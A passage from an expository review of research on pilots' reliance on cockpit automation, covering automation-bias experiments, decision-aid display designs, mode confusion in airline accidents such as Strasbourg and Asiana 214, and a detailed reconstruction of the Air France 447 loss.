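The same study of 144 students compared three kinds of instruction. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's directives and another that they must. They taught the third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and also told them to verify every directive. Out of six wrong directives, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's improvement was statistically reliable. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every directive. This made no difference, perhaps because the word appeared with right and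 wrong directives alike and so didn't help students decide which ones to doubt.

Explaining the errors therefore worked better than ordering students to check, though those who heard the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The explanation also did not help them catch problems the aid left out, possibly because a person who distrusts a directive knows exactly what to check, but catching an unannounced problem requires scanning everything while doing other tasks. If so, an air force could teach pilots to question an assistant's recommendations and still leave them just as likely to miss a threat the assistant never mentioned. The study did not test how long the benefit would last.

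Holding pilots more strictly responsible for what the automation does may not make them check it more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for their performance verified more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make the airline pilots feel accountable in the simulator experiment, it had no significant effect. The difference appeared only when they compared pilots afterward by how accountable they said they felt. Careful pilots may feel more responsible and also check more, in which case extra pressure from an employer would not make a careless pilot careful.

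### Routes around a storm

The aids in these experiments handled problems with a clear right answer. An aid that recommends a plan is harder to check, because the plan may rest on an assumption the pilot can't see. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) studied this with 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In four cases the pilots had to decide how to deal with bad weather on their planned route.

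Ten pilots drew their own routes from point to point on a map while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain or snow, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route at the start of each case, though they could still ask for others or draw their own.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer proposed a bad route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it routed the aircraft east between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. Of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the proposal, four chose that route, as did three of the ten who could request routes and one of the ten who could only draw their own. These groups are too small to prove much. If the system's design made no difference, a gap at least as large as four against one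 would still occur about three times in ten.

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic proposal worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups, so they had not accepted it blindly. Several tried a western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then accepted the computer's eastern route without thinking hard enough about the storms beside it. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots treated the computer's proposal as the default and judged the alternative more strictly.

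Layton and colleagues thought labels such as "overreliance" were too shallow to explain this, much as critics of the word "complacency" did later. They found a more specific mechanism in another case, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. In each group given computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed close to a line of thunderstorms. Of the ten who drew their own, only two flew that close and six gave the storms more room, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. To draw a route, pilots had to zoom in on the point where it turned past the storms, and there they began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. The others judged a finished route on a national map, where it looked fine. Layton and colleagues had designed the case but had not foreseen this effect.

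Pilots who drew their own routes sometimes chose worse ones. In a third case, the best route went north of a storm, and 19 of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes took it. Four of the ten who drew their own went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot drew a route around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

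The computer could search through many routes better than the pilots could, but the pilots were better at doubting the forecast, mainly when they had to build the route themselves. The same trade-off applies to newer AI systems that advise an airline crew on where to divert. If the system recommends an airport first, the crew's judgement is no longer independent of it. A crew that forms its own view first can check the recommendation better, if there is time.

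### Icing displays that inform or command

A pilot may have little time for that when the aircraft has ice on it and is approaching the ground. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two kinds of aid with 27 commercial pilots in a simulator. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, with ice on the wings in eight, on the tailplane in eight and nowhere in four. The location matters because the recovery from a tailplane stall is roughly the opposite of that from a wing stall, so a pilot who confuses them can make things worse.

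*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reported that pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases. Pilots with an aid whose information was right 70% of the time stalled in 18% of cases when it was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate.

If these rates apply to comparable approaches, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of them:

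0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%.

The pilots would have been better off without the aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time for them to match the 30% rate of pilots who had no help. These pilots seem to fail the test that the 80 students passed, although with nine pilots in each group the result is uncertain. They were not necessarily careless. If they did not know how often the aid was wrong, they could not work out how much to rely on it, and in an unfamiliar emergency they may have had little else to go on.

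An air force could calculate the same break-even point for a combat AI assistant if it measured how pilots perform with right advice, with wrong advice and with none. An accuracy figure such as 90% would not be enough, because the break-even point depends on how much harm wrong advice does and how well pilots perform without advice.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more damage on command displays than on status displays. A pilot whose status display reads "ice on the tailplane" still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the diagnosis does not fit. A command display removes that step. Bragg and colleagues suggested using commands when the pilot has to act immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would do serious harm. This is hard to apply to fighters because a decision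 to fire a missile may be urgent and also do serious harm if it is wrong.

There may be a better design than either of these. In an experiment on helicopter navigation, eight pilots used a basic display, a display that suggested one path, and a display that showed the whole range of possible paths. They found the best solution in 6 of 16 unusual situations with the suggested path, and in 14 of 16 with each of the other two displays. Yet the pilots preferred the display that suggested a path, especially in the unusual situations, where it hurt their decisions most. Designers who choose a display by asking pilots which one they like could easily pick the wrong one.

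## How do pilots lose track of what the automation is doing?

In mode confusion, the automation usually works as designed, but the pilot expects it to do something else. In February 2007, controllers cleared a Boeing 757 at 10,000 feet to begin its approach. The aircraft had to cross a point named ATANE at 10,000 feet or above. The first officer dialled 6,100 feet into the altitude window and chose a descent mode called flight level change. The captain later wrote in an incident report that this mode "provided no protection for subsequent altitude restrictions" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The aircraft had descended to about 9,400 feet just before reaching ATANE.

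### How the confusion arises

The 757 was in flight level change mode, so it descended straight towards the 6,100 feet set in the altitude window. If it had been following the flight management computer's vertical profile, it would have kept to a crossing altitude stored in the computer. The same setting was therefore safe in one mode and unsafe in the other, but it looked the same in both.

Modes can also change without a pilot's command. If a Boeing 737-300 pilot selects a rate of climb that the engines cannot sustain, the aircraft slows down, and the automation abandons the selected rate and switches to another mode to protect the airspeed. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, note that the rate of climb or descent can then change dramatically even though the crew has touched nothing.

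Sometimes a pilot's input changes the mode as a side effect. As an aircraft nears its target altitude, the autopilot enters a capture mode and begins to level off. On the Airbus A320, dialling in a lower altitude during capture could trigger open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the automation controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Sarter and Woods believe this contributed to the crash of an A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot probably did not realise that the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its earlier target altitude, where capture began. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

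The mode annunciator mostly shows which modes are active. It does not show what will make them change or what the aircraft will do next, so the pilot has to know that already. One crew told Sarter and Woods about a flight they had planned at 31,000 feet. Controllers kept them at 29,000, and the crew did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. The autopilot, autothrottle and vertical profile were all engaged, but the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew began the descent themselves, the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

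*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) concludes that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilot doesn't fully understand it, and the displays give weak feedback. It also found that crews generally discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour instead of from the displays. By then the aircraft is already doing the wrong thing, and there may be little time to correct it.

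### What pilots reported, and what they knew

In the late 1980s the researcher Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the 757. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to pilots of the 737-300. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

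The researchers had sent out 887 questionnaires, and only 15% of the pilots answered. Pilots who had incidents to report may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are less useful than the incidents themselves. More than 60 reports, the largest group, were about the vertical profile, whose calculations pilots could not see. Another 54 were about entries that the computer rejected because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and 28 were about mode changes that nobody had commanded.

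Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for their airline and six were finishing their training on it. Before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle is still setting takeoff power. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. Above 64 knots it enters a hold mode and leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, and one of the four who did mention it did not know why it mattered.

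With only 20 pilots in the sample, the true proportion who would leave out that step could be anywhere from a little over half to more than nine in ten. The pilots described the procedure instead of carrying it out, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand. In a real aircraft, others might have felt the levers move and done the same. But the question revealed a gap that years of normal takeoffs would not, since pilots rarely have to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots.

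The same pilots had trouble predicting ordinary mode changes. Only five could name both main annunciations that appear during the takeoff roll. Later the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path. The glideslope marker and the flight director bars vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice.

Experience helped with some tasks, but trainees and experienced pilots did not differ greatly on most of them. The six trainees accounted for nine of the eleven times a pilot entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would follow it. In the debriefing, pilots made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work around a gap in their knowledge for years by using only the few modes they know well, so surveys may understate the problem.

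A later study suggests that flying more hours does not fill these gaps. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed 178 questionnaires in which airline pilots explained events where properly working automation did something unexpected. When an aircraft overshot the runway's centreline after a sharp turn, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. A pilot flying by hand could also overshoot for the same reasons. Only 21% did so when an aircraft following the computer's vertical profile missed its crossing altitudes.

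In another scenario, which resembles Bangalore, a pilot dials in a lower altitude during capture, but this aircraft keeps climbing and never levels off. About half of the pilots could explain why. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted who did well. The pilots worked on paper, and some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft they flew, so they might have done better in their own cockpits. Still, fewer than one in 20 thought they knew only a little about automation.

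### Failing to notice what nobody asked for

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where the user typed a command meant for one mode while the machine was in another. These devices did nothing until the user acted, so the error was always something the user did, and its effect usually appeared at once.

Sarter and Woods (1995) argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that this account no longer covers aircraft that can carry out long sequences of actions by themselves. A pilot may now make an error by doing nothing, because the automation has changed modes and the pilot has not noticed or does not see that the change matters. They call this an error of omission. Their use of the term is broader than in Skitka's experiments, where the aid did not report a problem, because it includes cases in which the annunciator correctly showed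 the mode change.

Their argument rests on how the machines work and on particular cases, and they did not count both kinds of error over time. A simulation of complete flights on the A320, which was more automated than the 737-300, gave it some support. Pilots still made mode errors, and they seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all.

Surprises were also common outside the simulator. Spencer's *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion* (2000) cites a University of Illinois and NASA survey in which more than 80% of 168 pilots of highly automated airliners had experienced them. It reports that 39.3% of the surprised pilots never found out the cause and 42.9% needed someone to explain it. These figures add up to about 82%, close to the share of pilots who were surprised, so they may be percentages of all the pilots surveyed. Either way, most of the surprised pilots did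 not work out the cause themselves.

Spencer also describes an audit in which observers watched 184 airline crews on normal flights in 1997 and 1998. Automation was involved in 31% of the errors they recorded, more than any other category, and most of these were failures to verify a setting. About 85% of outcomes were inconsequential. Because most such mistakes do no harm, mode confusion is hard to study from accidents alone, and pilots have little reason to think their checking is inadequate.

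### Where pilots look

Crews who learn about mode changes from the aircraft's behaviour may not be looking at the annunciator, or they may look at it and not understand it. Randy Mumaw of Boeing, with Sarter and Christopher Wickens, tracked pilots' eyes to distinguish between these possibilities. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the experiment, in which ten captains and ten first officers, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

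During the flight, controllers changed the runway, altitudes and speeds, which forced the pilots to leave modes and re-enter them. At three points the researchers made the annunciator show a false mode, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle. Pilots could detect a false mode only by knowing which mode to expect. After the flight, each pilot took a test on how the automation worked.

The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the indications of how the automation was set. They often failed to verify modes they had selected and to notice modes that changed automatically. At other times they looked at an annunciation without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Both explanations were therefore partly right, and training pilots to look at the annunciator more often would solve only part of the problem.

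Pilots have good reason to watch speed and altitude, because both matter in every mode and a wrong mode will usually affect one of them eventually. But a mode can be wrong for minutes before it has any effect. The crew that forgot to update its cruising altitude would have seen normal readings until the descent should have begun.

Checking the displays, however often, would not help a pilot who doesn't know what they should show. Mumaw calls monitoring "intimately tied to knowledge of system behavior".

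### Drawing the machine and the pilot's picture of it

Researchers can find some of these problems before anyone flies. Asaf Degani, who studied cockpit automation at NASA's Ames Research Center, draws a machine as a set of states, with arrows for the events that move it from one state to another. He then checks whether the display gives the user enough information to predict which state each event will lead to.

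Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, apply this to a car's cruise control, using an incident Degani experienced on a rainy night. He had set it at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was engaged. He then took an exit and lifted his foot to slow down for a turn. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control accelerated the car, and he lost control as it sped into an empty intersection.

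For the driver's problem, three of the states matter:

| State | Who controls the speed | What happens when the driver lifts off and the car slows to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| On, but with no speed set | The driver | The car keeps slowing |
| Engaged at 40, with the driver overriding it | The driver | The cruise control takes over |
| Engaged at 40, with the driver's foot off the pedal | The cruise control | It is already holding 40 |

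In the first two states the switches looked the same, and the car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls what lifting off the accelerator would do. The driver could have worked it out by remembering earlier actions, but Andre and Degani require a display to work without that. The requirement is strict, but it is sensible because people get interrupted.

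The test can be written generally. Let d(s) be what the display shows in state s, and let b(s, e) be what the machine does when event e happens in that state. The display is inadequate if there are two states s and t, and an event e, for which

d(s) = d(t) but b(s, e) ≠ b(t, e).

An analyst can search for such pairs by comparing every two states that look alike, but the work grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 possible states and more than half a million pairs, so for an aircraft the analyst needs a computer and a good way to group states.

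A display can pass this test and still mislead someone who misunderstands the machine, so Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann developed a second comparison. The analyst draws another diagram, perhaps based on the training manual, of how the user thinks the machine works, and runs both diagrams through the same events. If the two end in different modes, the user will be wrong even after reading the display correctly.

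These methods suit machines with a definite list of modes. They could show whether a pilot can tell how much authority a combat AI assistant currently has, but they cannot reduce a neural network's learned tactics to a short diagram.

### Air Inter 148

An Air Inter A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew could set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window, and a button switched between the two. The French investigators thought it likely, though not certain, that the crew had mistaken the mode, so that an entry meant as 3.3 degrees commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

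At 145 knots an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet of ground per minute. The rate of descent for an angle of 3.3 degrees is therefore

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute.

The aircraft descended about four times as fast as intended, dropping roughly 40 feet further below its planned path every second. After half a minute, it would have been about 1,200 feet too low.

In a state diagram, the descent-angle and vertical-speed modes are separate states, and turning the knob has a different effect in each. The display labeled the active mode and showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as 3.3 and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as 33. The displays for the two states, d(s) and d(t), were therefore different, so the design strictly passed the test.

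The display passed Degani's test only because the test assumes the user will see any difference. Sarter and Woods pointed out that a pilot would never confuse "two thousand five hundred feet" with "two-point-five degrees" in speech, although the two entries looked almost the same on the display. A designer who uses Degani's method therefore also has to test which differences busy pilots notice.

### Asiana 214

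In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. It was too high, and the runway's glideslope was out of service. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot flying selected flight level change, the mode that had surprised the 757 crew in 2007. This time the altitude window was set to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the approach. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation added power and began to climb.

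The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Because flight level change was still active, the autothrottle went into hold. As in the 737-300, it stayed on but left the levers where the pilot had put them. Hold is useful to a pilot who is abandoning a takeoff, but on this approach it meant the autothrottle was no longer controlling the speed.

The pilot believed the autothrottle would not let the aircraft get too slow. On the 777, that was true in most modes but not in hold mode. The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103, and the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway, killing three of the 307 people on board.

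The annunciator had shown "HOLD", so the failure lay mainly in the pilot's understanding of the autothrottle. He thought it protected the speed whenever it was on, but it had at least two modes, and in HOLD it did not control speed. It would have gone back to controlling speed if the crew had switched off both flight directors, but one was still on. A pilot would have little reason to expect the flight directors, which display recommended pitch and bank, to affect the engines.

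Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. The NTSB's probable cause also included the crew's mismanagement of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the approach. The airspeed was in plain view and is normally among the things pilots watch most. But a pilot who thinks the automation is protecting the speed has less reason to check it, so the false belief may have weakened the check that would have exposed it.

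The NTSB's list of contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and their inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. A test pilot from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already objected to this behaviour during certification of the 787, which had a similar autothrottle, and Boeing had responded by adding an explanation to that aircraft's manual.

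### What changed, and did it help?

After Strasbourg, Airbus changed the window to show vertical speed in full, so that 3,300 no longer resembled 3.3. This is a good fix because it does not depend on pilots paying more attention. Its effect on accidents is almost impossible to measure because such crashes were already so rare.

The FAA formed a team to examine glass cockpits after several accidents, and the team reported in 1996. Woods and Sarter, who took part, warned against treating each incident as an isolated glitch to fix with a bulletin or a modified checklist. They thought design, training, procedures and certification had to fit together better. They also objected to attributing such accidents to "human error", because the designers had made some errors much easier to make than others.

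Boeing concentrated first on training. Mumaw explained that new displays would take a long time to reach the fleet because airlines keep their aircraft for decades. Courses for new glass-cockpit pilots mostly taught how to operate the automation, so Boeing began writing material on why each mode exists and when to use it. Mauro and colleagues later made a similar recommendation, that pilots should know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches that target or fails to.

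A working group of industry and government experts was still finding mode confusion 17 years after the 1996 report. Its 2013 report to the FAA contained 29 findings and 18 recommendations on how crews manage the flight path. An FAA rule that took effect the same year requires newly certified cockpit equipment to behave in ways that are predictable and unambiguous to the crew. In 2022 the agency issued guidance that treats managing the flight path as a single skill, whether the pilot is flying by hand or through the automation, and it asked airlines to train pilots to monitor the flight path.

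There is little evidence that all this has made mode confusion much rarer. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a news article, reports that the working group found automation surprise in 23% of accidents. This probably means 23% of the accidents relevant to flight-path management, which the group was studying. The article also describes a survey by researcher Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots averaged two episodes of mode confusion a year, most often with the vertical profile. The vertical profile also drew the most complaints in Sarter and Woods's survey. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show a trend, but the vertical profile has remained a problem.

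Airline accidents have become rarer since the 1990s, but so many other things improved over the same period that the decline is only weak evidence about mode confusion. Terrain warning systems, for example, can alert the crew to a dangerous descent whatever mode they think they are in. The A320 that crashed at Strasbourg had no such system. Similarly, the NTSB called for better low-speed warnings after the Asiana crash. These alarms do not prevent mode confusion, but they may give the crew time to avoid a crash.

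Better annunciators might prevent some mode confusion. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) describes a display that puts a green border around the speed, altitude or heading when the related mode changes. This puts the alert on numbers pilots already watch, which makes sense given the results from the 747-400. The 20 participants in a trial needed shorter looks at the new display and found the work less demanding.

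Shorter looks are encouraging, but a pilot can glance at a green border and still not know what the aircraft will do next. A more convincing trial would introduce wrong and unexpected modes, as the 747-400 experiment did, and compare how often and how quickly pilots notice them with the old and new displays.

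## What does the loss of Air France 447 show about automation?

On 1 June 2009, most of the automation on Air France 447, an Airbus A330, stopped working at night over the Atlantic, and two copilots who had been supervising it suddenly had to fly by hand. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. In the Strasbourg and San Francisco accidents, by contrast, the crews misunderstood automation that was still working.

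Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down, and recover the flight recorders. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, then reconstructed the flight almost second by second. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) remains the main source on what happened in the cockpit.

### The last four and a half minutes

At about 2:02 Universal Time the captain left to rest, as is normal on a long flight with three pilots. The junior copilot, aged 32, was flying from the right seat. The senior copilot, in the left seat, had more than five times as many hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet near a cluster of storm clouds. The junior copilot wanted to climb above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher.

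The A330 works out its airspeed from three pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably entered the tubes faster than the heaters could clear them, and the measured speeds fell sharply. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, with an alarm that sounds like a cavalry charge.

Because the speeds no longer agreed, the flight computers also changed the control law, the rules that turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The normal law limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, because the wing stalls and loses lift if this angle becomes too large. Under the normal law, a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. Under the alternate law that replaced it, the pilots had a stall warning but no stall protection, and the aircraft responded differently in roll.

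The junior copilot said "I have the controls". The airspeed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the computers use speed to correct the altitude reading, the displayed altitude also dropped by about 300 feet, although the aircraft had not descended that far. The aircraft rolled to the right. The copilot countered by moving the stick almost from one stop to the other, and also pulled back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded twice, each time for less than a second.

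The senior copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and mentioned the alternate law. He then read out fault messages from the screen in no clear order. The messages listed the systems that had dropped out but not the cause, which was bad airspeed data. The procedure for this situation was to switch off the autopilot, flight directors and autothrust, then set a pitch and thrust known to be safe. Neither pilot called for it.

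BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected to find out what had made the aircraft climb. In the simulation, without the junior copilot's stick inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. His inputs, rather than the weather, therefore caused most of the climb.

The senior copilot saw the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, and by 2:10:49 the pitch was a little above six degrees and the roll was under control. The left airspeed display was working again. But the aircraft was above 37,000 feet, still climbing, and about 50 knots slower than before the climb.

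For a given weight, the lift that a wing must produce stays the same as the aircraft slows, and lift depends roughly on the square of the indicated airspeed. At 223 knots, the speed on the left display when it recovered, the wing therefore had to work harder than at 275 knots by a factor of

(275 / 223)² ≈ 1.5.

It could do so only by meeting the air at a larger angle.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning, a voice repeating "stall" and a cricket sound, started again and lasted 54 seconds. The junior copilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. Two seconds later vibrations began, probably caused by the approaching stall. About 15 seconds after the warning started, all three displayed airspeeds agreed, at 185 knots. The same calculation now gives a factor of 2.2. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

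When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, roughly a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute. The nose was still above the horizon, the engines were near full power and the wings were rocking. Within seconds the airspeeds became invalid again and the stall warning stopped. At 2:12:02 the junior copilot said, "I have no more displays".

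He later made some nose-down inputs, but whenever the sensors gave a valid angle of attack, it was above 35 degrees. Ground-proximity warnings began at 2:14:17. The last recorded values, at 2:14:28, were a descent of 10,912 feet per minute, which is about 108 knots straight down, and a speed over the ground of 107 knots. Ignoring wind, the aircraft was travelling at

arctan(108 / 107) ≈ 45 degrees

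below the horizontal while its nose pointed 16 degrees above it. The attitude display alone would have suggested a climb. The altimeter contradicted it, but no instrument displayed the angle of attack.

### Bars that came back

The flight directors display bars that recommend pitch and bank, and the computers behind them need at least two speed measurements that pass their validity checks. Without these, the bars disappear, but the flight directors stay switched on. If two speeds agree again for about a second, the bars return without any action by the crew. This agreement is poor evidence that the speeds are accurate, because two iced probes can show similar wrong speeds.

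When the bars return, they may also give different guidance. Before the failure, they were guiding the pilots to hold 35,000 feet. After most of the interruptions, they came back in a mode that guided the pilots to hold roughly the vertical speed the aircraft had at that moment.

| When the bars were visible | What they were guiding the pilot to do |
|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruising altitude |
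| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Level off at the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:13:57 to 2:13:58 | Unknown |

The flight recorder stored when the bars were displayed but not where they pointed. BEA calculated their positions from the active modes and other data, including an airspeed that the recorder had not saved and that investigators could only partly recover. For two of the early periods, the investigators could establish only one limit on the bars' position. No camera or eye tracker recorded whether either pilot was looking at the bars.

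The most important appearance of the flight director bars was the longest, which lasted 53 seconds. The stall warning sounded for all but the first four. Once the aircraft stopped climbing, bars set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute would have indicated that the nose should be raised further, which is the wrong response to a stall. The junior copilot, who was pulling back during this time, therefore had a visual recommendation to raise the nose and an audible warning that required him to lower it. BEA cited laboratory research in which people tend to favour what they see when it conflicts with what they hear, and are more likely to miss an alarm under a heavy workload.

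If the pilot flying followed the flight director bars, he made a commission error much like those in the experiments with faulty directives. But the bars cannot have started the climb, because they were missing from 2:10:08 to 2:10:17, when he made most of the pull that raised the nose to 11 degrees. Their target of 6,000 feet per minute resulted from a climb he had already begun. He also does not seem to have followed them consistently, because the climb had slowed to about 1,400 feet per minute by the time they next appeared. The bars may well have encouraged him to keep pulling after the stall warning, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

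A combat AI assistant could have the same fault if it stopped giving advice when its sensors disagreed, then resumed with a recommendation based on the situation that had developed in the meantime. The pilot would have to notice both that the advice was back and that its goal had changed.

### A warning that stopped

The sensors that measure angle of attack are reliable only if enough air flows past them. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the A330's computers therefore reject the angle measurements and silence the stall warning to prevent false alarms. An aircraft in flight should never be that slow, but its airspeed probes can measure such a speed in a deep stall.

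At about 2:11:45 the stall warning stopped, although the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, far beyond the stall. About half a minute later the junior copilot pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the airspeed readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot in that position could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and BEA linked two of those restarts to nose-up inputs. The warning therefore did not consistently stop when the pilots pulled back and return when they pushed forward. They had also heard it continuously for 54 seconds before it first stopped, so its later behaviour cannot explain how they got into the stall, though it may have made the stall harder for them to understand and escape.

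The iced probes had already cut short the first stall warning. The angle of attack that triggers this warning depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. When all three probes gave very low speeds, the threshold jumped to about ten degrees, well above the actual angle. BEA calculated that with correct speeds the warning would have sounded for about five seconds and then for another two. The crew heard only two fragments of it, and the senior copilot asked "What is that?", possibly about the warning.

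One kind of sensor failure disconnected the autopilot, removed the stall protection, corrupted the airspeed displays and cut short the stall warning. These would have looked like separate problems to the pilots, who could not check one indication against another without knowing which ones depended on the probes.

### Thirteen other crews

BEA studied 13 other flights in which an A330 or its sister aircraft, the A340, lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and the stall warning sounded on nine. Every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. Most pilots concentrated on holding a normal cruise attitude or descended to gain a larger safety margin.

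None of these crews appears to have carried out the official procedure, even the steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. Four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. No crew seems to have switched off the flight directors. Two crews re-engaged the autopilot while two indicated speeds agreed but were both wrong. In a wider set of 17 reports, many pilots thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the rest of the situation.

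The comparison shows that the copilots' failure to use the procedure was typical, so it cannot by itself explain why their flight ended differently. The sustained climb was unusual. If the junior copilot had kept the nose near its cruise position, even without diagnosing the problem, the probes would probably have had time to clear.

A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM resembled the accident more closely. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled the nose up, one with full stick, and the stall warning sounded several times. They responded with strong nose-down inputs. Over four minutes the angle of attack reached ten degrees, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The TAM crew reacted abruptly at first, as the Air France 447 crew did, but recovered.

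Thirteen successes are also too few to show that the failure was safe. If crews lost control in one in five such events, a run of 13 without an accident would still happen about 5% of the time. The flights were not a random sample either, since BEA could study only those with enough data.

### How strong is each explanation?

The evidence is strongest for the probe failure. The flight recorder captured the drop in measured airspeed, and memory recovered from computers on the seabed shows that they rejected the data. But the left airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds at first, while one of the 13 other crews went without a valid speed for three minutes and 20 seconds. The probe failure explains why the pilots had to take over, but not why the aircraft stalled. Calling the probes faulty is also slightly misleading, because the models approved for the A330 met their certification requirements,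 which did not cover all the ice crystal conditions possible at high altitude.

BEA considered surprise a normal reaction to the disconnection. The junior copilot was already anxious about the weather, and within two seconds the aircraft was rolling past eight degrees under a control law unfamiliar to him. Automation that hands over when its data fail leaves the pilot to start flying with the same bad data, in conditions the automation could not handle, after hours of having little to do. Surprise can account for his abrupt first pull, but BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. Among other possibilities, it suggested that he was absorbed in controlling the roll or was half-consciously carrying out his earlier plan to climb. The recordings are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

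The evidence for weak hand-flying at altitude is better, because it includes the stick inputs of the copilot flying and the training the airline had given him. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, so a pull on the stick that would be harmless at low altitude can trigger it. The copilots had practised the approach to a stall while training on the smaller A320, but at low altitude. According to an Airbus training manual, the aircraft's protections made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes.

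The stall procedure at the time was to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust simultaneously, and instructors expected pilots to lose very little height. The junior copilot applied the thrust but increased the angle of attack. By then he had controlled the roll and brought the nose down to about six degrees, so poor handling was not the whole problem. He seems not to have understood what the aircraft was doing.

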